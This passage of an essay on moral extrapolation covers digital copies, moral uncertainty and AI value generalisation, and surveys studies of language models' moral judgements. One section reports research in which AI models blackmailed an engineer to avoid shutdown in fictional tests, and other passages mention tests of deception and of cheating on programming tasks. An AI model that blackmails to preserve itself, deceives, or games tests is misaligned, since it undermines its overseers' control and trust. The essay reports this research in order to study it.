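The cautious choice depends on what the system has to decide. It should not report a surgeon for killing someone unless the patient is dead under all three definitions. For ending treatment, suppose that treating a living patient as dead is a thousand times worse than treating a dead one as alive. If p is the probability that the patient is dead, ending treatment has an expected harm of 1,000(1 − p) and continuing has an expected harm of p. Ending treatment is better only if p is above 1,000/1,001, or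 about 99.9 per cent, so a system that gives significant weight to all three definitions would keep treating the transplant patient and call a doctor.

That works well for the transplant patient. Caution is harder to define for the patient on the ventilator, because the organs might save several other people who will die if everyone waits. The method also can't detect a split along a feature that none of its versions uses. And the doctor who answers the call may be no better able to decide than the system. Doctors could identify which organs had failed in a brain-dead patient, but people still had to decide whether such a patient was dead.

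### Whether new values follow from old ones

A system would need to ask less often if it could work out how people's values extend to new cases. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that it often could, because people want most things for the sake of other things. We can be sure that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen that stranger run away from one, because we know that the stranger wants to stay healthy and that scorpions sting.

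De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for such inferences. The value a person places on an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ),

where r(o) is the value o has for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome x. Suppose that a woman called Miriam rates catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Her expected loss from flu is 5 if she is vaccinated and 20 if she isn't, so vaccination is worth 15 to her, even if she has never had the chance to choose it. If she were immune already, it would be worth nothing. The same reasoning extends to disasters that have never happened. People would hate a catastrophe of some entirely new kind because it would destroy things they already care about.

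Spizzirri is much less hopeful, because AI systems change the world that people had in mind when they wrote down their values. Suppose that developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. Nobody had needed to distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones before. Or suppose that a system must get users' consent before it acts, and after some years they trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. They still consent in the old sense, but their consent no longer protects their independence. Spizzirri thinks that any fixed statement of values, whether a reward model or a written constitution, will come to fit the world badly in this way. Two older problems make the mismatch harder to repair. Facts about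 what people choose can't settle what they ought to choose, and values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure.

De Font-Reaulx's approach handles both examples fairly well. People wanted clear explanations so they could find out what the system was doing, which an unfaithful explanation doesn't show. They wanted a right to consent so that their own judgement would decide what happened to them. A system that had learned these purposes as well as the rules could identify which half of the split concept to keep.

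The approach fails when the value that splits is one people hold for its own sake. Most people want to survive, and many couldn't name a further purpose that survival serves. If a person divides in two or returns from an old backup, a system can't work out whether they got what they wanted by asking why they wanted to survive. The approach also can't determine how much worse one outcome is than another. A system could infer that people would hate the extinction of humanity, but whether they should think it ten times or a trillion times worse than the death of a billion people depends on how much value further generations add, and their other values don't settle that. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as whether it should help someone smoke who would quit if they knew the risks.

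Spizzirri objects to freezing a statement of values, but not to writing one. On this view, retraining a system every few months would not be enough, because its target would stay fixed between retrainings. Its values would have to keep developing through its dealings with people, and Spizzirri admits that nobody knows whether this is possible. The consent example suggests a danger in this approach. If users have come to trust a system too readily, and it keeps learning its values from them, it will learn that their trust is fine. An old, fixed rule against manipulation might at least help someone notice that its values had drifted.

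### Tests on dilemmas about human life

Experimenters can test how well a model's moral judgements carry over to unseen dilemmas, but "unseen" can mean several things. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) started from 680 dilemmas that divide human judges, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon fight again. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote out how a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in strict duties) and a virtue ethicist would each reason about them. An and Du then used reinforcement learning to train a small four-billion-parameter model on 119 dilemmas where the three theories disagree, and tested it on another 50. They rewarded the model mainly for choosing the right action for the theory, with a bonus for using words typical of it.

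The scores compare the theories with each other and add up to 1. On the 50 new dilemmas, training for utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics had no effect, perhaps because the model already leaned that way. These are the best scores at any point in training, so they overstate how well the method works. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

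The experiment tests interpolation in the sense used here, because the 50 test dilemmas come from the same collection as the training dilemmas, offer two actions each and concern people in familiar kinds of trouble. An and Du call them out-of-distribution because the model had not trained on them. The model may also have found a shortcut. In the dataset's evaluation set, the deontological action was listed first about 75 per cent of the time. If the test always presented the actions in that order, a model could do quite well by favouring the first, much as the CoinRun agents did well by going right.

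When people disagree, their judgements give a model less to fit. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum where readers tell people whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of about 32 human verdicts. They asked ten language models for the same number of verdicts and compared the share of "acceptable" answers. The average gap was 0.25 for OpenAI's GPT models and 0.28 for Anthropic's. The models mostly agreed with people when the human verdicts were nearly unanimous, but the gap for the GPT models rose to about 0.34 when people were evenly split.

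Chance explains some of this. Even a model that reproduced public opinion perfectly would show an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma, because 32 verdicts are a small sample. The rest comes mainly from the models repeating one verdict, usually "acceptable", when people would give both. A model that gave the same verdict every time would have a gap of 0.5 on an evenly split dilemma and almost none on an easy one. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, against 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common, and they cited autonomy four times as often as people did.

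These dilemmas are about as familiar as moral problems get, and the models' training text probably included similar ones from the same forum, so the gap can't be a failure of extrapolation in any strong sense. But it is discouraging for cases about copies or enormous populations, where philosophers disagree at least as much as forum readers do about these dilemmas. A model may well give one confident verdict on those cases too, and we could learn nothing from its confidence.

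A familiar case can also become unfamiliar through a change that shouldn't matter, such as irrelevant text placed before it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their verdicts when a dilemma follows a short passage about, say, a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages made one small model more than 30 per cent less likely to choose the moral action. That model also did worse after cheerful and neutral passages, so much of the drop came from having any extra text at all. Compared with a neutral passage, the largest drop was somewhat over 10 per cent. GPT-4.1, a more capable model, often showed no significant change.

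Pictures can have a similar effect. *ABHBench* (2026) has models act as an agent facing dilemmas between humans and androids, taken from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Of the models tested, 75 per cent behaved significantly differently when the same dilemma came with images instead of text alone. These dilemmas are closer to questions about digital minds than anything on an advice forum, but a model whose answer depends on whether there is a picture can hardly have a settled view of what we owe to androids.

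### Training for one situation and testing in another

In 2025, Anthropic found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the safety training for the Claude models of the time had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests a model had tools and could act by itself. In that setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, perhaps including science fiction about dangerous machines. It behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude.

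Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests, in all of which the AI refused to misbehave. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These reduced misconduct as much as the best of the test-like examples, using one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment.

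These results suggest that reasons help by narrowing down the rules a model could learn from an example. Many different rules would forbid blackmail in a particular story, and an example that contains only a refusal is consistent with all of them. An explanation of why the blackmail was wrong excludes most of them. Training on the near-copies was closer to overfitting, since it improved the test score without much improving the model's behaviour in general.

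In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained on the usual data with the same amount of computing power, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separately designed tests and significantly worse on three. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the new conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

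Baines and colleagues found that trained values carried over weakly, whereas both companies report that they carry over well. The companies tested their own products with their own methods, which is one reason for caution, but I don't think the results contradict each other. The two charter rules belong to an invented world, so a model can learn to follow them only through practice. Honesty is common throughout human writing, so a little training on honest answers about medicine may be enough to bring out a pattern the model already has.

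This result is encouraging evidence that models can apply ordinary morality in unfamiliar settings, but it is much weaker evidence about how they handle moral questions that are themselves unfamiliar. Everyone agrees that a machine with email access shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so the researchers knew the right answer before they ran the test. They don't know whether a million duplicates should have a million votes, so they can't grade a model's answer to that question in the same way.

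*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) comes closest to testing remote cases. The researchers took a small model already trained on texts about compassion for animals, then trained one copy on general helpfulness and another on computer programming. They tested the models on morally uncertain scenarios, some of which concern the welfare of AI systems and new kinds of beings. On the English scenarios, the original model scored 58.0 per cent, the helpfulness copy 46.4 per cent and the programming copy 71.9 per cent. Across English, Malay and Hindi together, the two copies scored almost the same, partly because the programming copy replied in Hindi more often and both wrote poor Hindi.

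Training a model on programming harmed its moral judgement less than training it to be helpful, according to another AI that scored the answers. The scoring AI gave credit for things like admitting uncertainty and being open about trade-offs. Those are good habits when considering a new kind of mind, but a model can have them and still reach wrong conclusions.

### Inherited errors and added ones

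Like Beckstead's second compass, a model trained on human judgements keeps the errors that people share. Their random mistakes largely cancel out if the judgements come from thousands of people. But if people respond too little to large numbers, or favour humans over every other kind of being, a model that predicts their judgements perfectly will do the same.

Some of these shared errors come from particular groups of people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that mostly English training text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 1.75 million moral judgements in one widely used collection came mostly from educated American crowd workers. Seawell and colleagues point out that people who rate answers for AI companies rarely have instructions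 about animals, so the ratings hardly reflect animals' interests. The effect of irrelevant passages also has a human parallel. In old experiments, people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute what such experiments show.

Leaving out human labels doesn't prevent models from inheriting these errors. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used models trained only on text. An algorithm searched for moral verdicts that were consistent and that the model could predict from one another, a method that resembles reflective equilibrium. On everyday questions, at least 81 per cent of the verdicts matched human ones for all four models. The models must have picked up these judgements from human writing, and making the verdicts coherent can't remove an error that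 runs through all of that writing. The results were weakest on questions labelled utilitarian, although these only asked which of two ordinary events was more pleasant. One model scored 60 per cent on them, where guessing would score 50.

Models also make mistakes that the people they learn from don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study of self-driving car dilemmas in which people preferred some options only to a degree, but models chose those options almost every time. If 70 per cent of people would swerve, a model may swerve nearly every time. Other studies it describes found that models' verdicts changed with the language of the question. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* adds that models may endorse a principle and then judge concrete cases differently, or adjust their justifications to suit whoever seems to be asking. People do both of these too, but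 they don't usually change their view of a dilemma when it is translated.

Copying a model makes the shared errors worse. A thousand human advisers will make some different mistakes, but a thousand conversations with one model will tend to repeat the same ones, so r in the earlier formula is close to 1. Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they learn from much the same text. When Russo and colleagues pooled verdicts from all their models, the average gap between models and people shrank only from 0.25 to 0.22.

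Humans can often tell when a case is outside the range they learned from, which Franklin and colleagues consider an advantage over AI systems. Someone who sees an unfamiliar animal knows that it is unfamiliar, whereas a classifier trained on wolves and foxes will usually label it as one or the other. But people don't always notice when a moral case is unfamiliar. Those who think average well-being is what matters don't sense that anything has changed as they move from happy populations to miserable ones. A developer could train a system to flag such changes, and machines might eventually do this better than people.

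### When people are out of their range too

Most plans for keeping an AI system's values sound ultimately rely on a person to approve, correct or decide. The AI safety writer Wei Dai has pointed out that AI may put people in situations where their own values are unreliable. Suppose a system has learned to ask before it does anything unusual. It asks a man whether he would like ten copies of himself to share his work, or asks a government whether to fill a moon with contented digital minds. The system has behaved as it should, but the man has never met a copy of himself, and the officials' feelings about contentment come from knowing a few hundred humans.

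People have faced new moral situations before, and often learned from them. Greene said that good intuitions need relevant experience and feedback, and both take time. Doctors had decades to get used to transplants. If AI systems produce a new kind of case every month, people will judge each one before they have seen how the last turned out. They may also take advice from the same systems, which make some of the same errors people do.

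How much this matters depends on what we want the systems to do. Joe Carlsmith, one of two lead authors on Claude's constitution, raised this question in his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* A system that settles the future of humanity by itself would need values that match ours, or better ones, in the cases where nobody can check them. A system that helps with ordinary work, refuses to deceive or harm people and stops when a case looks strange needs far less. It could be safe even with quite alien views about a trillion digital minds, provided it never acts on them. The experiments on blackmail and deception give some reason to think that developers can build this more modest system, though the charter experiment shows that a few bad examples can easily undo their work. But the modest system would leave strange cases for people to resolve, and they have to extrapolate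 too.

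## What to do when an extrapolation cannot be trusted

A digital mind that couldn't decide whether to marry might copy itself and ask the copies. *New in Draft* credits Robin Hanson with an example of this kind, in which a person runs a thousand duplicates of herself in a virtual environment, with the relevant information and plenty of time to think. If nine hundred of them reach the same conclusion, she would probably have reached it too, so she acts on it. The duplicates then cease to exist. They might despair at this, feel relieved, or not mind because each thinks of itself as a temporary version of someone who carries on.

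Suppose Ruth plans to make a thousand conscious copies of herself, let them think for a month, and delete them after taking their advice. Deleting them resembles killing a thousand adults, which would be monstrous, but it also resembles forgetting a month of one's life, which is only a misfortune. Principles that fit our judgements about killing and forgetting may therefore not settle whether Ruth can go ahead. She could rely more on her background beliefs, refuse to apply her principles here, avoid creating such cases, approach them in small steps, or divide her confidence among several theories.

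### Relying more on priors

Beckstead argues that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should rely on our priors. Two extreme cases make this plausible. A scientist who gets measurements from God can reject any hypothesis that doesn't match them exactly, while one whose instrument always reads 6 can rely only on priors. The reliability of moral intuitions is somewhere between these extremes.

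In ethics, priors include hunches, views about the nature of morality, and general standards such as a preference for simple theories. Someone with that preference might accept the doctrine of double effect, the view that harm is harder to justify as a means than as a side effect, even if a more complicated principle matches more intuitions.

Beckstead expects a great deal of error, partly because people in the past confidently accepted slavery and the subjection of women. One could object that those mistakes were self-serving prejudices, unlike mistakes about population or risk. He replies that neglecting future generations also benefits the powerful at the expense of people who can't defend themselves. Ruth's case fits the same pattern, because she gains if ending a copy is harmless and the copies are entirely in her power.

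A simple calculation shows how much difference the expected error can make. Let the badness of ending a month-old copy run from 0, for no loss at all, to 10, for a loss as bad as an ordinary death. Ruth's prior is centred on m with a spread of t, her intuition gives the value y, and she expects errors of typical size s in such intuitions. If both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, her best estimate is

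w × y + (1 − w) × m, where w = t² / (t² + s²).

Suppose Ruth has always believed that a conscious adult's death is very bad, no matter who else survives, so m is 7 and t is 1. But when she pictures a copy ending, little seems lost to her, so y is 2. If s is 0.5, her intuition gets a weight of 0.8 and her estimate is 3. If s is 3, the weight falls to 0.1 and the estimate rises to 6.5.

Either estimate counts heavily against the plan. If the losses add up, a thousand endings are as bad as 300 ordinary deaths on the first estimate and 650 on the second. Ruth would have to judge each ending less than 0.001 times as bad as an ordinary death for the thousand together to be less bad than one death.

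However, her prior may be no more trustworthy than her intuition. She formed her belief about death in a world where nobody else had the dead person's memories. Beckstead himself thinks that judgements about general principles are less reliable than most people suppose. If Ruth takes this seriously, she should increase t as well as s. With both at 3, the weight on her intuition is 0.5 and her estimate is 4.5, with a spread of about 2.1, compared with about 0.95 when t was 1 and s was 3. Doubting both sources makes her less certain and gives her no reason to favour the theory.

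A preference for simplicity doesn't help much either, because several simple principles apply to the case and they disagree. The blog post *Future-proof ethics* recommends applying basic principles consistently instead of judging case by case. It would count every being that can feel pleasure or suffer, and aim at the greatest good for the greatest number. If the copies enjoy their month, running them adds about 83 years of pleasant life, so by those principles Ruth should go ahead unless she has a better use for the computers, but an equally simple rule against killing forbids it.

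Hanson has proposed a third principle, that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else objects. Ruth wants the advice, and she consented to the plan before she divided. But a copy who, on its last day, wants to go on living does object, and it is no longer clear that Ruth's consent was also the copy's.

### Refusing to apply the theory

Hanson arrived at his principle by arguing that if moral intuitions contain very large errors, we should choose the simplest rule that captures most of morality. In the LessWrong post *Nonparametric Ethics*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that we have enough moral data to support more than a few short rules. He also warns that people underestimate how much error-prone reasoning they need to apply a short rule. Ruth, for example, would need such reasoning to decide who counts as "nobody else".

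Yudkowsky prefers a method from machine learning that assumes no particular shape for the curve. It estimates the output for a new input by averaging the outputs of, say, the ten nearest known inputs. He thinks equality before the law works in a similar way. If judges could fit each verdict to the individual, they would favour their friends, so we require them to treat similar cases alike.

This method avoids the wild values of a polynomial. For the earlier sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the average of the three nearest outputs is about 1.7 whether the input is 7 or a million. But the method only repeats what happened at the edge of the known range. One reader asked how it could work in regions far from any data. Another answered that one should avoid extrapolating if possible, by collecting relevant data.

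Ruth could try the method anyway. On her scale, forgetting a month after a head injury might score 1 and murdering an identical twin 10, which gives an average of 5.5. But to decide whether both cases are similar enough to the one she is judging, she would need to know whether it matters more which memories disappear or who loses them. A reader of the post made a similar point about killing. We need a moral theory to know that self-defence makes a killing morally different, and that a family's wish to avenge its honour does not.

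Powers gives a different reason to leave some cases out, based on a distinction between moral laws and moral models. A moral law has no exceptions and helps make actions right or wrong. A moral model only predicts, from a description of a case, whether an action is right or wrong. Models can be useful even if incomplete or partly false. The Standard Model of particle physics predicted the Higgs boson, though it leaves out gravity, and biologists can predict what will pass through a cell membrane without knowing any exceptionless law of biology. We can even use several models that contradict each other.

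A single counterexample refutes a proposed law, but it need not make us change a model. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a runaway trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people. If someone diverts the trolley, it will hit one person, and the impact will stop the tractor. In a second version, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor. If a model designed for choices about harming one person to save many gives a bad answer here, Powers thinks we could conclude that we shouldn't have applied it to a case with a tractor.

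Powers recommends fitting a model to cases that we can generate by a simple rule and that require the same kind of evaluation. She supports this with Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Philosophers would judge all of these cases with the same tools, and a simple rule probably generates them, since her students nearly always succeed when given five minutes to invent new ones. "Harm one to save many" likewise generates both Switch and Footbridge, but the tractor cases seem to need an extra clause. Powers doesn't say how complicated a rule may be, and she allows that some odd cases may be important for other reasons.

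This test excludes complicated cases better than it excludes remote ones. "Multiply the population by a trillion" and "make a copy" are both very simple rules. A philosopher could follow Powers's advice about tractors and still extrapolate to astronomical populations.

Still, Ruth can treat the rule against killing as a model of a world in which each person has one body and one stream of memories. She can then keep the rule for ordinary life without amending it to suit the copies, but this leaves her with no rule for them. That does no harm while the copies are imaginary, and she can avoid the question by asking her friends for advice instead. Once the copies exist, she can't avoid it, because ending them, pausing them and keeping them running are all decisions about how to treat them.

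Society may face a similar decision without having chosen to. Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before we know whether they are conscious. According to *The Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023), if we treat such systems as persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we don't, we may wrong them terribly. If we refused to apply any moral theory to them, we would in practice be treating them as property, because that is how we treat machines by default.

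### Keeping life familiar

People can avoid some of these decisions through how they design AI persons. The Policy of Humanlike Design, which Schwitzgebel discusses in *Strange Intelligence*, would give AI persons lives enough like ours for existing rules and institutions to work. Designers would ask which features of human life our rules depend on and build those in, rather than ask what a theory implies about copies. Under a strict version, Ruth couldn't copy herself at all. If the rules let every AI person divide once a year, her line would take ten years to reach a thousand, and by then the earliest copies would have lives and opinions of their own.

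Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed in a 2015 paper that we should design AIs so that people react to them in ways that reflect their real moral status, and that we should avoid creating AIs whose moral status is unclear. Ruth's copies might satisfy the second principle if we are sure that Ruth has full moral status. But even if a copy is clearly a person, it could still be unclear how bad it is for that person to end after a month.

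Banning the experiment would deprive Ruth of less information than she might expect from 1,000 copies. If each copy has a 90 per cent chance of advising her to marry, a majority of just eleven copies would give that advice about 99.97 per cent of the time. The other 989 would tell her almost nothing new. The copies would also share her blind spots, so their agreement would show what she would decide after long thought but not whether the marriage would be happy.

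Other uses would be harder to give up. A thousand copies of a good medical researcher might cure a disease years earlier, so a ban could harm patients. The AI persons would also lose a freedom because the rest of us hadn't worked out how to count them.

The policy may also preserve mistakes we already make. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, ask whether giving AI systems humanlike or mammal-like features would reinforce biases in favour of our own kind that we should be trying to overcome. They also assume that nobody should create unhappy AIs, or destroy happy ones, just to match people's perceptions of them. If we only ever met minds that resembled ours, we would have no chance to discover that we were wrong about other kinds. The policy also works only if nearly everyone follows it, because a single company selling cheap copying would bring back all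 the difficult cases.

### Going a little further at a time

A reader of *Nonparametric Ethics* suggested that a powerful AI should let us evolve at our own pace and attend to questions as they become relevant, rather than imagine a transformed society and reshape humanity to fit it. Ruth could be equally cautious by running one copy for an hour, asking it what the hour was like and how it felt about ending, and using the answers to decide whether to run two. If she doubled the number each time, she would have ten chances to stop before passing a thousand.

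This approach needs new experience, and under it Ruth should prefer steps she can undo. Deleting a copy is irreversible, but she can restart one that she has paused and stored. Pausing may still wrong a copy who wanted to live without interruption, and someone must pay for the storage. But if Ruth later decides that ending copies is as bad as killing, she can restart the ones she paused.

Making sure that Ruth learns the right lesson is harder, because a copy who dreaded the end is not there afterwards to complain. To get reliable feedback, she has to ask the copies before they stop, and let those who want to continue do so. If minds can merge, she could also take back their memories and remember facing the end herself. Even then, people who don't mind ending will make the most copies, so surveys of copies may show growing contentment simply because fewer of those who object get copied.

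Experience can also change what people care about. Suppose each doubling reduces Ruth's reluctance by 5 per cent, too little for her to notice. After ten doublings it has fallen by about 40 per cent. She may have learned that copies suffer less than she feared, or she may have become used to ending them. Most slaveholders lived with slavery all their lives without learning that it was wrong.

A reader of *Future-proof ethics* raised the same problem about technology in general. If our descendants treat human life in a way that horrifies us, technology may have degraded their values, or it may have undermined beliefs we never had good grounds for. The reader was unsure but thought we should take the second possibility seriously.

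Ruth can protect herself a little by writing down, before the first run, what evidence would make her more or less willing to continue. If her attitude later changes, she can check whether she has learned anything she would have considered relevant at the start. If she hasn't, she has probably just become used to the runs. This test is imperfect because people sometimes have to live with a fact before they see that it matters. Someone who has never had children, for example, might not list everything about parenthood that would change their mind.

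### Dividing confidence among theories

Ruth may have to decide before experience settles anything. She could then score each option by multiplying the value that each of several moral views gives it by her confidence in that view, and adding up the results. This method needs a probability for each view and a common unit for their values.

Suppose we measure value in months of good life. A better decision about marriage is worth 12 months to Ruth, each copy enjoys its month of thinking, and an ordinary death is as bad as losing 480 months. The value of running the thousand copies then differs between the views.

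| View | Ruth's confidence | Value of running the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a copy is no worse than forgetting a month, and its month adds nothing | 70% | +12 |
| Each copy's pleasant month is a gain, and ending it is no loss | 25% | +1,012 |
| Ending a copy is as bad as an ordinary death | 5% | −479,988 |

The weighted total is about −23,700, so Ruth shouldn't run them, although she is 95 per cent confident in views that favour running them. The total would become positive only if her confidence in the third view fell below about 0.06 per cent, with the other two views kept in the same proportions.

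This seems sensible while the unlikely view is a warning against killing. But Ruth might also give one chance in a thousand to a view on which any conscious life, however short, is worth a million months. That adds a million to the total, so she should run the copies after all. In each case, an improbable view with very large numbers determines the answer. As with reckless rules about risk, hedging against extreme theories may lead her to follow one.

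The common unit is also a problem because someone who believes in an absolute right to life doesn't measure killing in months. Ruth could instead give each view equal influence by scoring its preferred option +1 and the other −1. Running the copies then scores +0.9 and not running them −0.9, which reverses the first result. Carlsmith calls the formal methods for handling moral uncertainty "janky" and suspects that people often appeal to such uncertainty without using any method, because the appeal lets them return to common sense.

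It may be better to hedge without numbers. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* recommends caution wherever moral theories, or theories of consciousness, would give very different advice. This doesn't always help, since both options in the dilemma about disputed persons carry serious risks. But Ruth can look for an option that none of her views strongly condemns. For example, she could run eleven copies and let each choose whether to continue or go into storage. She would still get nearly all the advice, and no copy would have to end.

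### If there is no moral truth to find

The calculation with priors assumed that there is a correct number for the badness of ending a copy, which Ruth might get wrong. A moral anti-realist denies that there is an objective fact about this. In the first of two essays on this problem, Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist would fit principles to intuitions at all. Scientists avoid overfitting because simpler curves often predict the world better. If ethics doesn't describe anything outside us, we might as well follow our intuitions case by case and accept whatever principle fits them, however complicated, or use no principle at all.

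Carlsmith finds two common reasons for making one's values consistent inadequate. Some anti-realists say they just like consistency, but that would be one preference among many, and a stronger one, such as horror at the Repugnant Conclusion, could easily outweigh it. Others point out that anyone with non-transitive preferences may pay to trade in a circle, as the dying woman might with the devil's tickets. Carlsmith replies that such circles seldom arise in real life, that people can often see them coming and refuse to trade, and that removing one means giving up a preference that some part of the person cares about, which a small financial saving may not justify.

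In the second essay, Carlsmith gives three better reasons for fitting principles. Doing so shows people which combinations of commitments are possible, helps them see what they are actually doing, and lets them choose what to become. A man who declares that all men are equal while owning slaves has a false picture of himself, and he can discover this by applying his own principle.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, a woman eating pork hears about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped metal crate and plans to slaughter it. She is horrified, then remembers that farmers treat pigs in much the same way, but she feels nothing for the pigs. She wonders whether she cares about dogs because they have soft fur. But the thought of a hippo in a crate also horrifies her, so soft fur can't be the explanation. She has learned something about her own responses, though she still has to decide what to do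 about the pigs.

On this account, an extrapolation error lies in a person's own views rather than in a gap between her verdict and an independent truth. Ruth might believe that nobody should kill a person for advice, that her copies are persons, that ending them is killing, and that she may end them after taking their advice. Her mistake is to think she lives by all four beliefs, which no one can do. Or she may hold a consistent view that she would reject if she clearly understood what it meant for the copies. If she makes neither mistake, extending her principles to copies is partly a decision, and somebody else could extend the same principles differently without being wrong.

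It can then be hard to tell an error from a value. *Ethics is not geometry*, another LessWrong post, points out that we often can't say whether a mental shortcut is a bias or a preference. Ruth's feeling that little is lost when a copy ends might be either. If it is a preference, it makes no sense to estimate how far such feelings usually are from the truth. She can still ask how much it differs from what she would accept after learning more, but Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. Reflection could lead her to almost any view, and it is unclear why that view should have authority over her now.

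Simple principles keep some of their appeal, for a different reason. Carlsmith admires total utilitarians for knowing what they are promoting, whereas people who say their values are complicated may not know what they are doing in the world. Scott Alexander has said that if every set of principles leads somewhere terrible when extended to infinity, he will refuse to extend them. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can force Alexander to accept the terrible conclusion, but adds that this freedom doesn't let him keep contradictory beliefs. Carlsmith also admits that anti-realists have more difficulty explaining what was wrong with slaveholders, beyond their having different values from ours.

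### Using the approaches together

Ruth can easily combine priors with hedging, because her confidence in each theory partly consists of her priors. But she can't use either to correct the other if all her theories come from the same familiar range of cases. Both also conflict with treating theories as models of ordinary life, since a model's simplicity is no reason to trust it on a case it was never meant to cover. She can still use all three approaches at different times. While nothing forces her to choose, she can leave the rule against killing as it is and decline to apply it to copies. If she must act, she can make a rough estimate from her priors and look for an option that isn't wrong under any serious theory.

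Humanlike limits on copying are a good starting point for gradual change, but making them permanent would prevent people from learning whether they were needed. Lawmakers could allow one copy a year at first, require a copy's consent before anyone switches it off, and relax the limit only after hearing from both copies and originals. To guard against drifting values, they could record in advance what evidence would justify each change. Someone still has to decide when a step has gone well, so priors and hedging remain necessary, though each decision requires a smaller extrapolation.

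If a thousand copies are already running when Ruth first has doubts, she can no longer keep the case from arising, and if she refuses to judge it, the plan to delete them remains in place. She can still pause them, ask them what they want and delay any deletion.
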